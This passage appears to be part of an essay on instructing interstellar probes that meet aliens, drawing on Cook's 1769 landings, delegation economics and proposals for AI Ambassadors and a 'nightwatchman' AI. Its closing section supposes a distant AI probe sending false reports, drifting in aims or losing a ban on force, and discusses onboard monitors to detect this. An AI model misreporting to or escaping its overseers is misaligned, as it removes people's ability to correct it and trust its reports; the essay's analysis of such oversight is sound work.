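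Pausing at one inhabited system sacrifices far less than pausing the whole expansion. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, probes fly directly to other galaxies instead of spreading from one system to the next. Their descendants could reach nearly every star in a galaxy within two or three generations of arrival. If one probe stops to wait for a reply from Earth, the others keep going.

If the sender paused for 200 years at one Sun-like star, it would lose about one fifty-millionth of the star's lifetime output of light, but the star would still be there afterwards. Pausing the whole expansion for 200 years would put about 600 galaxies permanently out of reach, though that is only one in 25 million of the total. If every probe had to stop while one in Andromeda waited for an answer, the exchange would take five million years and put about 15 million galaxies out of reach.

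Watson's probes spread from system to system, so a pause at one system could delay launches to the stars beyond it. The sender could avoid most of that delay by using uninhabited systems as staging posts, or by sending other probes around the waiting one.

Ord's figures include only losses from the expansion of the universe. A local pause could also lose the sender a system if another civilisation claimed it while the probe there was waiting. The sender's other probes could still continue to their own targets.

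## Can instructions sent in advance replace an answer?

A probe that cannot wait for Earth's answer needs another source of instructions. *Standing instructions* are rules its makers give it before the encounter for what to do in described cases. Earth could also keep sending new instructions, called an *update stream*, without waiting for the probe to ask. Both let the probe act at once, but the people writing them have to guess what it will find.

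Nobody has sent a probe with such rules, but governments have long sent ships with them. James Cook's first voyage to the Pacific is a well-documented case.

### Cook's two sets of instructions

The *Endeavour* left England in August 1768 under Cook, a British naval lieutenant. He was to watch Venus cross the Sun from Tahiti, then search for a southern continent and, if he found none, explore New Zealand. The Royal Navy and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, shared the cost, and both gave him written instructions.

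The National Library of Australia's *James Cook's secret instructions* reproduces the navy's orders of 30 July. Cook was to seek friendship and trade with any inhabitants and treat them with civility, but stay on guard against surprise. He could claim useful places for the king "with the Consent of the Natives". In unforeseen emergencies, he was to consult his officers and do whatever best served the voyage.

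The Earl of Morton, the Royal Society's president, added a set of "Hints" on 10 August. He called shedding the inhabitants' blood "a crime of the highest nature", according to the text printed in the National Museum of Australia's *Important advice*. He regarded them as the legal owners of their land and thought they could justly drive off intruders, even if their fears were mistaken. Much of his advice can be written as if–then rules.

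| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The inhabitants oppose a landing, even killing some of the crew | Try every gentle method before firing at them |
| They need convincing of European power | Shoot a bird, or put a bullet through a hut |
| The crew need water or food | Mime drinking from an empty jug, or chewing |
| The crew manage to land | Leave small gifts, withdraw in the boats and watch before landing again |
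| A fight is unavoidable and some inhabitants die | Show the survivors that it was self-defence, and treat them humanely |

Morton left other and "more important" matters to the travellers' judgement. He died that October, according to historicaldance.au, almost a year before Cook reached New Zealand.

### The first landings in New Zealand

Cook landed at Tūranganui, on the east coast of the North Island, on 8 October 1769, when his instructions were 14 months old. He crossed a river to speak to some people on the far side, leaving four boys with a small boat. In his journal entry *9th October 1769*, Cook wrote that four men came out of the woods and would have seized the boat. The coxswain in charge of the boats fired over their heads. They stopped and looked round, but ignored a second shot. The third killed a man named Te Maro as he was about to throw his spear.

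Te Waitohioterangi (2022), in *Te Paepae o Te Rātū*, tells the story from the perspective of Rongowhakaata, a Māori tribe of the bay, using oral tradition, genealogy and the ship's journals. In this account, Te Maro's group probably came to make a ritual challenge, though they may also have thought the strangers were hostile or easy to attack. A speaker quoted in the Gisborne Herald thinks nobody will ever truly know.

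The next day about 50 armed men faced Cook's party across the river. Tupaia, a priest and navigator who had joined the ship in Tahiti, found that the men could understand his language, and 20 or 30 of them swam over. The British warned that they would kill anyone who snatched anything. A man named Te Rākau then took a short sword from Charles Green, the expedition's astronomer.

Joseph Banks, the ship's naturalist, wrote in his journal entry *9 October 1769* that he called for instant punishment and fired small shot at Te Rākau's back. By his account, Te Rākau kept retreating, waving the sword, until the surgeon shot him with a musket ball. The party also wounded three others. According to Te Waitohioterangi, Te Rākau had first offered a greenstone weapon in exchange for the sword, and Green had turned away. Banks's journal partly supports this, since he wrote that the men offered to exchange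 weapons but also tried to snatch them.

Cook next decided to surprise some of the inhabitants, take them aboard and win their friendship with presents. That afternoon he tried this on a fishing canoe with seven people in it. In his entry *10 October 1769*, he wrote that he had a musket fired over their heads, expecting them to surrender or jump into the sea. They fought back with whatever was in the canoe. The crew shot and killed two or three people by Cook's count, or four by Banks's, and captured the three survivors, whom Te Waitohioterangi identifies as Hikirangi, Haurangi and Marukawiti, aged 18, 15 and 10.

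The crew fed and clothed the three and took them ashore the next morning. When 150 to 200 armed men approached, the captives showed them their presents, and one man crossed the river to talk. Te Waitohioterangi thinks sparing the boys may have saved the landing party.

Counts of the dead still differ. Clarke (2020), writing as British high commissioner in *Here's why the UK wants to strengthen its relationship with New Zealand*, said the crew killed nine Māori. A joint statement by four local tribes, quoted in The Spinoff's *Maori and Pacific voices on Tuia 250*, refers to nine ancestors "shot or injured". Adding Te Maro's death to Banks's figures gives six dead and three wounded, which fits the tribes' wording.

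Historians also disagree about the Rongowhakaata account. In commentaries published with Te Waitohioterangi's work, Anne Salmond praises its detail about the people involved, while Paul Moon objects that it relies too much on a slender oral history and too little on the eyewitness journals. The account and the journals agree on the main sequence of shootings. They differ most on what Te Maro and Te Rākau meant to do, which the British could not know either.

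### Why the written restraint failed

Cook was not there when the coxswain shot Te Maro. The coxswain had only moments to decide, and he tried warning shots first. Morton had suggested killing a bird in flight, which would have shown what a gun could do, but a shot into the air only made a noise. On the second day a musket ball struck the water in plain sight, and Banks wrote that the men across the river stopped their threats at once.

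The decision to shoot Te Rākau depended on what counted as a threat. Morton allowed firing in self-defence, and Banks thought the party's safety required it to punish the theft. But Te Rākau was moving away, and the British had tried very little between losing the sword and killing him. They had also improvised a rule that snatching was punishable by death, which made it harder to let the sword go.

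The attack on the canoe shows how a good aim can lead to a bad action. The navy had told Cook to cultivate friendship, and he concluded that kidnapping people might achieve it. Neither document mentioned kidnapping. Cook admitted in his journal that his reason for seizing the canoe did not justify him, but added that he would not stand still and be "knocked on the head". He was invoking self-defence in a fight he had started. Morton's exception would have been much safer if it had excluded dangers the crew created.

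The two sets of instructions also conflicted. Morton insisted on consent before any European nation occupied land. The navy required consent for claims on the southern continent, but its separate instruction to take possession of newly discovered islands didn't mention consent. *Cook's achievement*, in New Zealand's official encyclopedia Te Ara, says that Cook made proclamations at two places in New Zealand within four months of arriving. In 1770 he claimed the east coast of Australia for the king. The National Library of Australia's *Hints offered to the consideration of Captain Cook* treats this as proof that he put his duty to the Crown above Morton's advice.

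The same page says Cook took the Hints to heart and was unusually respectful for his time, while Te Waitohioterangi says he ignored them. A single voyage cannot show how many people would have died if Morton had written nothing. Another encyclopedia page, Te Ara's *First sighting and landfall*, attributes the deaths partly to Māori dealing with strange newcomers in a traditional way, which no instructions to the crew could have changed.

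A probe would avoid some of Cook's difficulties, since it would not need fresh water, could stay in orbit, and could go unarmed. But it would have no interpreter like Tupaia, because its makers could not supply one for a language that nobody on Earth had heard. Even with Tupaia, whose language was close to Māori, the two sides at Tūranganui misunderstood each other.

### Rules in the form of "if" and "then"

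A standing instruction pairs a condition with an action, such as not landing if the probe finds life. A full set also needs an order of priority for rules that conflict and a default for when no rule applies. The rules may include sealed orders. James Cook was to open the navy's secret packet only after finishing his work in Tahiti, and a reader of an essay by the former diplomat Michael Michaud suggests similar sealed instructions for a probe that meets aliens.

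No one can list every possible case, because the number grows too quickly with each fact that could affect the decision. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways. The default for unlisted cases therefore matters a great deal. The navy's default let Cook use his own judgment. A probe's default could be to change nothing and report home, which is safer in most cases, but not when an asteroid is approaching.

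The probe also has to interpret the conditions in its instructions. Michaud asks what should happen if a probe sends back ambiguous evidence, or finds something so unfamiliar that nobody is sure whether it is alive. A probe might also fail to recognise intelligence in a society that neither sends radio signals nor pollutes its air. Designers could replace "if there is intelligent life" with a threshold, such as "if the probability of intelligent life is above 1%". But if the probe landed on 100 planets where it put the probability at just under 1%, and its estimates were accurate, about one of those planets would probably have intelligent inhabitants.

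### A sample rule for an inhabited planet

The following rule is an illustration, short enough to check by hand.

1. Never land, mine or use force.
2. If anyone on the planet uses technology, stay hidden and send them nothing.
3. If they send the probe a message, reply that it is peaceful and has asked its makers for instructions.
4. If they ask it to leave, leave.
5. If a natural disaster will kill most of them before Earth can answer, prevent it.
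6. If two rules conflict, obey the one with the lower number. If no rule applies, change nothing and report to Earth.

This version has a fault that the designers could find before launch. Rule 2 forbids the reply that rule 3 requires, and rule 2 has priority, so the probe would never answer anyone. Swapping the two rules would fix that. Other faults appear only when the probe meets particular situations.

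| What the probe meets | Where the rule breaks |
|---|---|
| Large animals that build mounds and trade shells | It does not say whether this is technology |
| A radar beam that sweeps over the probe every day | It does not say whether radar is a message, and a reply might reveal a probe that nobody had noticed |
| One country that asks it to leave and another that asks it to stay | "They" does not identify who speaks for the planet |
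| An asteroid on course for people with good telescopes | Hiding has priority over rescue, so the probe lets them die |
| An epidemic that medical advice could stop | The probe may not send the advice |
| A spacecraft flying straight towards it | No rule applies, so the probe stays where it is, whether this is an attack or a greeting |

Designers could put rescue above hiding, but the probe would then have to reveal itself whenever it predicted a disaster, even one the inhabitants could handle alone. Another reader of Michaud's essay would put non-interference first. The reader starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans or let them come to harm, and adds a rule against interfering with alien cultures that overrides them all. That rule settles the conflict, but a probe obeying it would have to let the asteroid hit.

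Broader wording covers more cases but leaves more to judgement. Morton's "every other gentle method" applies to almost any confrontation, but the crew had to decide which methods were gentle and when they had tried them all. The rule "Do not shoot anyone who is moving away" covers far fewer situations, but it would have protected Te Rākau whether he was stealing, trading or doing something the British did not understand.

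The most dependable rules therefore limit the probe's own actions and do not depend on what the aliens intend. A probe can detect that it is landing far more easily than it can judge whether a gesture is hostile. Designers can build some of these limits into the hardware. For example, a probe with no landing gear cannot make a soft landing, however it interprets its orders. Such limits prevent many kinds of harm, but they give no guidance on whom to answer or when to help.

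### How old are the newest instructions?

When a probe has travelled a distance *d* at speed *v*, the rules loaded at launch are *d*/*v* old. Earth can send a stream of updates, but the newest one available when the probe arrives left Earth *d*/*c* earlier. A probe going to a star 100 light-years away at half the speed of light arrives 200 years after launch and receives the update that Earth sent in year 100.

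| Speed of the probe | Arrives in year | Age of the launch rules | Newest update left Earth in year | Age of that update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 900 | 100 years |
| 0.2*c* | 500 | 500 years | 400 | 100 years |
| 0.5*c* | 200 | 200 years | 100 | 100 years |
| 0.9*c* | 111 | 111 years | 11 | 100 years |

The stream of updates helps slow probes most. For a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, it replaces thousand-year-old rules with hundred-year-old ones, but at nine-tenths it saves only 11 years. Updates can never bring the rules' age on arrival below *d*/*c*.

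### What does asking add?

Suppose the probe travelling at half the speed of light also sends Earth a question when it arrives, and Earth takes ten years to decide.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 200 | The probe arrives and sends its report and question |
| 300 | Earth receives them |
| 310 | Earth sends its reply, along with that year's routine update |
| 410 | Both messages reach the probe |

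People wrote both the reply and the routine update in year 310, so the human judgement, law, science and moral views behind them are 100 years old when the messages arrive in year 410. The reply differs only because its writers had studied the probe's report, which is 210 years old by then. In general, the judgement in a reply is *d*/*c* old on arrival, and the report that prompted it is 2*d*/*c* + *D* old.

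The report's value again depends on how fast the target changes. If the target is a world of microbes, Earth can reply by approving a particular landing site that no routine update could have specified. Even with an industrial society, Earth could learn from the report about things that change slowly, such as the inhabitants' bodies or the structure of their language.

Once the report reaches Earth, the people writing routine updates can use it too, so every message the probe receives from year 400 onwards can reflect what it found. The stream of updates is most valuable in the two centuries before that. During that time, a probe relying on referral alone would have only its launch rules, which would be 400 years old by the end. With the stream, its newest instructions are never more than about 100 years old.

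During those two centuries, however, the updates have to cover situations that their senders have not seen, and they are still if–then rules with the weaknesses of the sample rule above. For example, people on Earth can tell the probe that they now think it wrong to hide from a society that has begun searching for visitors, but the probe must still work out whether this society has begun searching.

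### Which updates should the probe accept?

Each update needs a sequence number and, like any message from Earth, a valid signature. It should also contain the complete current rules. If Earth sent only the changes and one message was lost, the probe could apply new exceptions to a rule that Earth had withdrawn.

When Earth relaxes a rule, the probe could wait before acting on the change, because a correction cannot overtake the message it corrects. If Earth mistakenly permits a landing and notices the error five years later, the correction arrives five years after the permission. A probe that waited ten years before acting on any such permission would receive the correction in time. The wait matters little if the probe has found only microbes, but it might need to be shorter for permission to rescue someone.

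New restrictions could normally take effect at once, since obeying one by mistake usually does less damage than landing by mistake. The exception is an action already under way, which the probe should bring to a safe end before complying. If a ban on moving asteroids arrived halfway through a deflection, for example, stopping might leave the asteroid on a worse course.

Updates should also state the facts they depend on, so the probe can check those facts before acting, as it would with a reply. For example, "You may land if you have found only microbes" is safer than "You may land".

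### What should the probe do if Earth falls silent?

The stream might stop because the probe's receiver has failed, Earth's beam is missing the probe, a government has cut the budget, or nobody is left to send anything. From 100 light-years away, these causes can look identical. Updates would also keep arriving for 100 years after Earth stopped sending them. If Earth stopped in year 150, the last update would arrive in year 250, 50 years after the probe reached its target.

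The probe must first allow for its own motion when timing messages from Earth. While it moves away from Earth at half the speed of light, messages sent once a year arrive once every two years by Earth's clocks, or about every 21 months by its own. A command-loss timer that ignores this could raise false alarms throughout the flight.

A staged response would suit these uncertainties.

| Stage | What the probe does |
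|---|---|
| It misses several messages | Tests its receivers, searches the sky around the Sun and keeps its latest rules |
| Its permissions expire | Stops any risky activity that needed Earth's continuing approval, and asks Earth what has happened |
| Its question goes unanswered for longer than 2*d*/*c* + *D* | Follows final instructions that Earth wrote for this case |

The second stage works only if permissions expire. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes hypothetical space embargoes that rely on expired access keys instead of naval patrols. Similarly, Earth could let the probe take samples for five years at a time and renew the permission every year. If Earth disappeared, the permission would lapse without anyone having to cancel it.

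The final instructions are harder to write. If Earth were gone, the probe might hold one of the last records of humanity, and its makers might want it to share that record with the inhabitants. But silence cannot prove that Earth is gone, which is another reason not to treat it as permission. An order to make contact after 200 years of silence would also take effect if the receiver had an undetected fault, and anyone who wanted the probe to make contact could trigger the order by jamming the signal.

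If losing contact with Earth can only add restrictions on the probe, there is much less to gain from jamming its signals, but the probe may end up watching forever without being able to help. A few narrow duties could stay in force to prevent this, such as secretly deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise kill all the inhabitants. The case for that rescue depends on the asteroid and the inhabitants, so it is just as strong if Earth no longer exists.

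Messages might also start again after centuries of silence. The probe could check the new sender's signature and the record of how authority passed down, as it would for any successor. After such a long gap, it should obey new restrictions immediately but wait longer than usual before using new permissions, in case someone had found an old key.

### Should the rules be fixed at launch?

One advantage of fixed rules is that nobody can alter them by forging a message or seizing the transmitter. The inhabitants could also rely on them, because a promise never to use force is more credible if the probe cannot receive an order to break it.

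However, fixed rules preserve their authors' mistakes. Morton's Hints were humane for 1768, but they also advised Cook on how to convince people of "the superiority of Europeans". Views of the landings have changed more recently. According to RNZ's *Gisborne iwi on British 'collisions'*, commemorations of the 150th and 200th anniversaries failed to mention the people the crew had killed. For the 250th, in 2019, Clarke expressed the British government's regret for the killings, though DW's *Britain expresses 'regret' over historic killing of Maori* (2019) notes that she did not apologise. Someone writing rules for contact in 1969 might have used Cook's landing as a model, but in 2019 would more likely have used it as a warning.

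Later views are not always better, however, and a probe that accepts every revision can be trusted only as far as its latest sender can. One compromise is to let updates add protections for the inhabitants but never remove any. This would stop a cruel successor from ordering an attack, but mistaken restrictions would build up because no update could remove them. After centuries of additions, the probe might be unable to do anything useful.

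A better compromise is to permanently ban a few of the probe's own actions, such as using force and making copies, and leave most other rules open to revision. A middle group of rules could change only if Earth sent the same amendment twice, 30 years apart, so that a brief change of government could not alter them. In the half-light-speed example, updates sent in the first 100 years reach the probe before it arrives, so an amendment that Earth proposed in year 40 and confirmed in year 70 would take effect long before arrival.

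Revising the instructions also works only if the probe obeys them. Michaud warns that an intelligent probe might change during its journey, either by connecting information in new ways or through radiation damage, and might then make choices its senders never intended. Earth could send corrected rules, but would have to wait to learn whether they had worked. If an update left Earth in year 100 and reached the probe as it arrived at its destination in year 200, Earth would have no evidence of whether the probe had obeyed until year 300.

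## Can a decision-maker near the probe stand in for Earth?

Someone or something near the target still has to interpret standing instructions and updates. The probe's makers could go further and appoint a *local decision-maker*, which is a person, group or AI system at or near the probe with authority to decide without asking Earth. This removes most or all of the wait, but people on Earth then face the consequences of choices they did not make.

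### When does delegation pay?

Economists who study this choice inside companies call the person with authority the *principal* and the one who acts for them the *agent*. The principal can let the agent decide, or ask the agent for a report and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their aims don't conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty about the situation. If the principal asks for a report instead, an agent with slightly different aims has a reason to slant it. The principal knows this and discounts the report, so useful detail is lost.

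This result doesn't depend on signal delay, so delegation can be the better choice even when both people work in the same building. Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The probe would also have to wait as long for a veto from Earth as for an answer.

For yes-or-no questions, however, taking the agent's advice can work as well as delegating. In *Accept or Reject*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) studied decisions to accept or reject a project of uncertain quality, and found that an uninformed principal does equally well either way if the agent's bias is small. If a probe asks only whether it may land, the main drawback of asking is therefore the delay.

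A simple illustrative model combines bias and delay. Possible actions are points on a line, and the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best action for Earth. The local agent sees the situation correctly but wants something slightly different from what Earth wants, so it always misses the best action by its bias, *b*, and the loss from delegating is *b*².

Earth wants the best action, but its answer is out of date when it arrives. If the best action drifts at random, the expected squared error grows by a fixed amount each year, *σ*². Each year without a decision also costs *k*, for example because some harm continues in the meantime. The loss from referral is then

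(*σ*² + *k*)*T*, where *T* = 2*d*/*c* + *D*.

Delegation wins when *b*² is the smaller loss, which happens beyond the distance

*d* = (*c*/2) × (*b*²/(*σ*² + *k*) − *D*).

Suppose *b* is 10 and *σ*² + *k* is 1. Delegating leads to a loss of 100 units and referral to a loss of one unit per year of waiting, so the two are equal after 100 years. If Earth takes ten of those years to decide, 90 remain for the signals to travel both ways, and delegation is better beyond 45 light-years.

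| Case | Loss from delegating | Loss from referral, per year | Earth decides (years) | Delegation wins beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 1 | 10 | 45 light-years |
| Half the bias | 25 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 light-years |
| Twice the bias | 400 | 1 | 10 | 195 light-years |
| Slow decision on Earth | 100 | 1 | 50 | 25 light-years |
| Delay costs ten times as much | 100 | 10 | 10 | Any distance |
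| Delay costs a hundredth as much | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | About 5,000 light-years |

The last two rows correspond roughly to a fast-changing society and a world of microbes. A good holding action lowers *k*, which makes referral worthwhile over longer distances. An approaching asteroid raises *k* sharply.

Nobody can yet measure *b* for a machine that will work unsupervised for centuries, so the formula cannot give a real distance. The model also assumes that the agent never misreads the aliens and that Earth never misreads the agent's report. It assigns a finite loss to every mistake, although some mistakes could destroy a society.

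### Charles Elliot in China

In 1841, during a war between Britain and China, both governments rejected the terms their negotiators had agreed to. On 20 January, Captain Charles Elliot, negotiating for Britain, reached a preliminary agreement that included the transfer of Hong Kong. A British naval party occupied the island six days later.

The news reached the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, on 9 April, 79 days after the agreement. *Queen's Joke About Hongkong* reproduces the letter he wrote to Queen Victoria the next day, in which he called himself "greatly mortified and disappointed". He thought Elliot had ignored his instructions just when the fleet's success would have let Britain dictate the terms. Palmerston and the Chinese emperor both rejected the agreement, and the war continued. Palmerston recalled Elliot, and the emperor had his own negotiator, Qishan, brought to Beijing in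 chains.

Palmerston was complaining about bias, since Elliot knew what London wanted and settled for less. The historian John Carroll notes that European merchants also criticised Elliot for not extracting more from China. But an agent can depart from the principal's wishes without choosing badly. Elliot's terms were milder for China, and a local decision-maker who knew the aliens might likewise treat them better than its senders would.

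The situation also changed while letters were at sea. In June, two months after Palmerston wrote to the Queen, Elliot began selling plots of land in Hong Kong. Britain rejected his agreement but kept the island.

If a probe 100 light-years from Earth made an agreement with aliens, it would have to wait at least 200 years to learn whether Earth accepted the agreement. The probe would have to tell the aliens which promises were final and which needed Earth's approval. If Earth disowned a promise the probe had called final, the aliens would have good reason to distrust the next one.

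### Governing across light-years

London could at least dismiss Elliot and send Sir Henry Pottinger to replace him. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) argued that interstellar governments would lose even this control. He used *dispersion* to mean the distance between political units, or the time they need to communicate. He thought dispersion makes empire "virtually impossible" if neither ships nor messages can travel faster than light.

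Freitas quoted a science fiction writer on the reasons. A force sent to punish a rebellion would arrive to find the rebels' grandchildren, or a planet that had already put the rebellion down. Officials could collect money for a rescue mission, certify that the ships had left and keep the money, and nobody might notice for 60 years. Freitas also thought democracy needs more debate between distant units than autocracy does, so it is practical only when those units are not widely dispersed. If he was right, settlements light-years away could take little part in the broad consultation that the SETI declaration calls for.

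On Earth, he found mostly tribal government and short-lived alliances among the islands of Hawaii and Samoa, and similar patterns among desert and Arctic peoples. These examples fit his argument, but Britain ruled distant colonies when letters took months. His argument also concerns people who might rebel, whereas designers might be able to build a probe that obeys without the threat of punishment.

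Freitas suggested that a government could partly make up for distance by placing outposts near the places it wanted to control. A settlement with authority over contact decisions in its region would be one version of this. If a probe can wait *W* years in total and the regional centre takes *D* years to decide, the centre can serve probes within

*d* = *c*(*W* − *D*)/2.

The last column of the table gives the volume within 100 light-years of Earth divided by the volume each centre can serve. The number of centres needed would be higher, because spheres cannot fill a space without overlapping.

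| Longest wait | Centre decides in | Radius of its region | Centres needed within 100 light-years of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 year | 4.5 light-years | At least 11,000 |
| 20 years | 2 years | 9 light-years | At least 1,370 |
| 50 years | 10 years | 20 light-years | At least 125 |
| 100 years | 10 years | 45 light-years | At least 11 |

Even a ten-year wait is long for some questions. If the right decision about an industrial society changes every 15 years on average, the centre's answer has only about an even chance of still being right when it arrives. Regional centres suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether to share knowledge with a farming society.

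Regional centres would take centuries to establish, so they could not help the first probes. The people living there would develop their own laws and interests, and might want the resources around the planet they were deciding about. Dessein found cases where the principal does best by delegating to an intermediary rather than to the informed agent. A regional centre could be that intermediary, but only if its aims stayed closer to Earth's than the probe's did.

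### Putting human minds on board

Carrying the decision-makers on the probe removes the wait. A human crew would need a huge ship, so Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, considered *whole brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a human brain, which nobody has made yet. He estimated the mass of a probe that could run a program with the computing power of a human brain, assuming technology he expected by about 2050.

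| Part | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Computer | 40 |
| Solar cells | 100 |
| Radiators to get rid of heat | 100 |
| Other equipment | 20 |
| Total | 260 |

Hein estimated that transporting a living person would require a mass of around 100 tonnes. By these figures, a craft carrying one emulated mind would weigh more than a crewed ship does per passenger. But he expected computers to improve enough to make emulation the lighter option within this century.

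Hein's design gets most of its power from the target star, so the computer can run at full capacity only after arrival. The minds could spend the journey in storage instead of living through centuries of isolation, which could help preserve their original values. However, some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that any program could reproduce a human mind. Hein notes that if intelligence depends on its physical body, designers could not simply copy it into a spacecraft.

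An emulated person might understand what a human would want better than a list of rules could. But a few people chosen before launch would not represent all of humanity, and copies of the same person would share that person's blind spots. They would also be out of date by the time a slow probe arrived. After a thousand-year journey, their moral views could be as foreign to people on Earth as medieval views are today.

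### Predicting what Earth would say

The probe could instead carry an AI that predicts Earth's answer. Designers might train it on records of past decisions and on practice consultations about invented encounters. Updates could add new examples to keep the predictions as current as the signal delay allows.

The probe could test this AI by recording each prediction, sending the same question to Earth, and comparing the prediction with Earth's answer when it arrived. For a probe 50 light-years away, the first comparison would take over a century, although many questions could be in transit at once. Practice cases on Earth would give results sooner. If the predictions matched Earth's decisions in 300 independent cases, Earth could be 95% confident that the AI would get no more than about 1% of similar cases wrong. That confidence would not extend to a real alien society unlike any of the practice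 cases.

Deliberation can also change people's minds, so an AI that predicted Earth's decision from opinion before a debate might get it wrong. To predict the outcome of the debate, it would have to foresee arguments nobody had yet made. If it expected Earth to be closely divided, it could report that there was no clear answer, and the probe could take a holding action. Even a correct prediction would not settle who had the authority to act on it. People on Earth might accept such an AI for urgent questions but object to it deciding for them when there was time to ask them.

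### Hein and Baxter's Ambassador

Hein and Baxter give a machine more responsibility. Their paper describes four types of intelligent probe. An Explorer carries out a planned mission, a Philosopher devises its own research, and a Founder builds places for people to live. The fourth, the Ambassador, handles first contact on humanity's behalf within limits agreed before launch.

They suggest that people should publicly debate those limits and agree on a protocol that balances the opportunities of contact against the risk of exposure. For example, the Ambassador might hide the direction it came from. The Ambassador would also need political judgement. Bracewell had suggested that a probe could avoid stirring up rivalries by speaking through a single competent body, such as NASA in Earth's case, but other groups might see that choice as taking sides.

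Hein and Baxter model contact as a *stochastic game*, a mathematical description of several agents acting in a changing situation. It specifies:

- the possible states of the world
- the actions open to each agent
- the chance that a combination of actions leads from one state to another
- a reward for each agent

At each step the Ambassador chooses an action, such as observing, sending a message or withdrawing. It then watches the response and revises its model of what the aliens want.

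The paper goes too far in claiming that a meeting between one Ambassador and one alien agent must be competitive because the aliens' rewards would almost certainly differ from the Ambassador's. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have different destinations, but both want to avoid a crash. The game allows for such mixed interests, and an Ambassador that assumed competition might create a conflict that neither side wanted.

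They also argue that an Ambassador could not prove that a more advanced alien AI was safe, even with access to all its code. They rely on Löb's theorem from logic. Roughly, if a system can prove "if I can prove a statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system therefore can't establish in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, and they extend this limit to reasoning about a more powerful AI. But the theorem does not rule out every proof about a particular program, and a simple checker can sometimes verify a proof found by a far more capable system. People on Earth would face the same limits, so the argument gives little reason to prefer referring the decision to them.

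Training an Ambassador is a more practical difficulty. Hein and Baxter point out that an Explorer using today's kind of AI would perform poorly in surroundings unlike its training data. The first Ambassador would have no alien encounters to learn from. Hein and Baxter suggest sending the record of an encounter home so that engineers could train later AIs on it.

Earth could then transmit a new AI to the probe, as Hein and Baxter propose for cases where AI develops quickly in the solar system. They also imagine a "traveling AI" that moves at light speed, runs on a probe's computer, gains experience and transmits itself home or to another star. Like any other update, a new AI would be *d*/*c* old when it arrived.

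Transmitting an AI to the probe would be slow but possible. An AI with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. If a one-megawatt laser with very large optics delivered 300,000 photons a second to a one-square-metre receiver, and each photon carried one bit, sending the AI would take about ten months. Sending it back to Earth at the 260 bits a second that Parkin calculated for a small probe at Alpha Centauri would take nearly 1,000 years.

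The probe's computer would also have to run software that engineers wrote long after launch. A forged AI would be far more dangerous than a forged instruction, because whoever sent it could take over every later decision.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes using AI to enforce rules on distant settlers. Its title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property and does little else. The paper warns that people settling other stars could waste resources in a race to expand, cause suffering on an enormous scale, or trigger a catastrophe that spreads to other systems. It argues that enforcement has to be local and prevent violations instead of punishing them, because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach another galaxy.

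Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a *nightwatchman*, an AI far more capable than any human. It would work as follows:

1. The nightwatchman keeps enough power over the new settlement that nobody there can defeat it.
2. It monitors large industrial sites, computing and new AI systems for prohibited activity.
3. It stops any probe from leaving unless that probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and follows the rules on expansion.
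4. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote.

It could also enforce contracts between star systems and perhaps collect taxes, but would otherwise leave settlers to govern themselves.

The paper also raises serious objections to its own proposal, which could lock in a bad set of rules. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while rules that were too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around them.

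A shared flaw could also affect every settlement at once. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but each new design is another chance for a dangerous mistake. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all have the flaw. With ten designs, the chance that all are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10%. That matters if a single rogue system could endanger all the others.

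Extensive surveillance would also conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. The authors say they would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules. They accept that nobody can achieve perfect reliability today.

Forethought designed the nightwatchman to police settlers, and mentions aliens only as a possible threat to defend against. But the nightwatchman could also protect aliens. Its rules could forbid anyone from landing on an inhabited world, mining in that world's system or using force there. The existing ban on seizing others' property would prevent much of this if it covered aliens. The nightwatchman would be well placed to enforce these bans because it would control the settlement's industry and launches.

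It would be less useful for decisions that call for diplomacy. A probe cannot work out from a ban on force whether to answer a signal or which country to speak to. The rule against astronomical suffering might require it to interfere in an alien society, which would conflict with a rule to leave aliens alone. Aliens would also have no vote when humans changed the code. Its authority over settlers rests on overwhelming power. Seeking the same power over aliens would amount to conquest, and more advanced aliens might defeat it.

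### Would a distant AI obey?

All of these AI proposals depend on the machine staying within its limits after people can no longer intervene. Michaud points out that people on Earth would learn only years later whether a probe had obeyed. If the probe sent false reports, they might never find out. They would therefore want a separate monitor on board with its own transmitter and cryptographic keys.

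Michaud compares this with military robots over which people keep only a last-ditch veto. He sees one advantage in losing control of a probe far from Earth, where it would pose the least risk to humans. The inhabitants of the system it has reached would not share that advantage.

A probe's aims might also drift during the journey. The delegation model can include this drift as a loss of *ν*² for every year since launch. At a tenth of the speed of light, each light-year of distance adds ten years to the flight but only two to the exchange of messages, so greater distance favours delegation only if *ν*² is less than a fifth of *σ*² + *k*. In the worked example, a drift of 0.1 a year would move the break-even distance from 45 to 90 light-years. At 0.2 or more, delegation would never be the better choice.

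Replication gives errors more chances to build up. If a probe and its descendants each made two copies, the 38th generation would contain about 275 billion machines, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way. If each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a ban on force, nearly 4% of that generation, or about 10 billion machines, would lack the ban.

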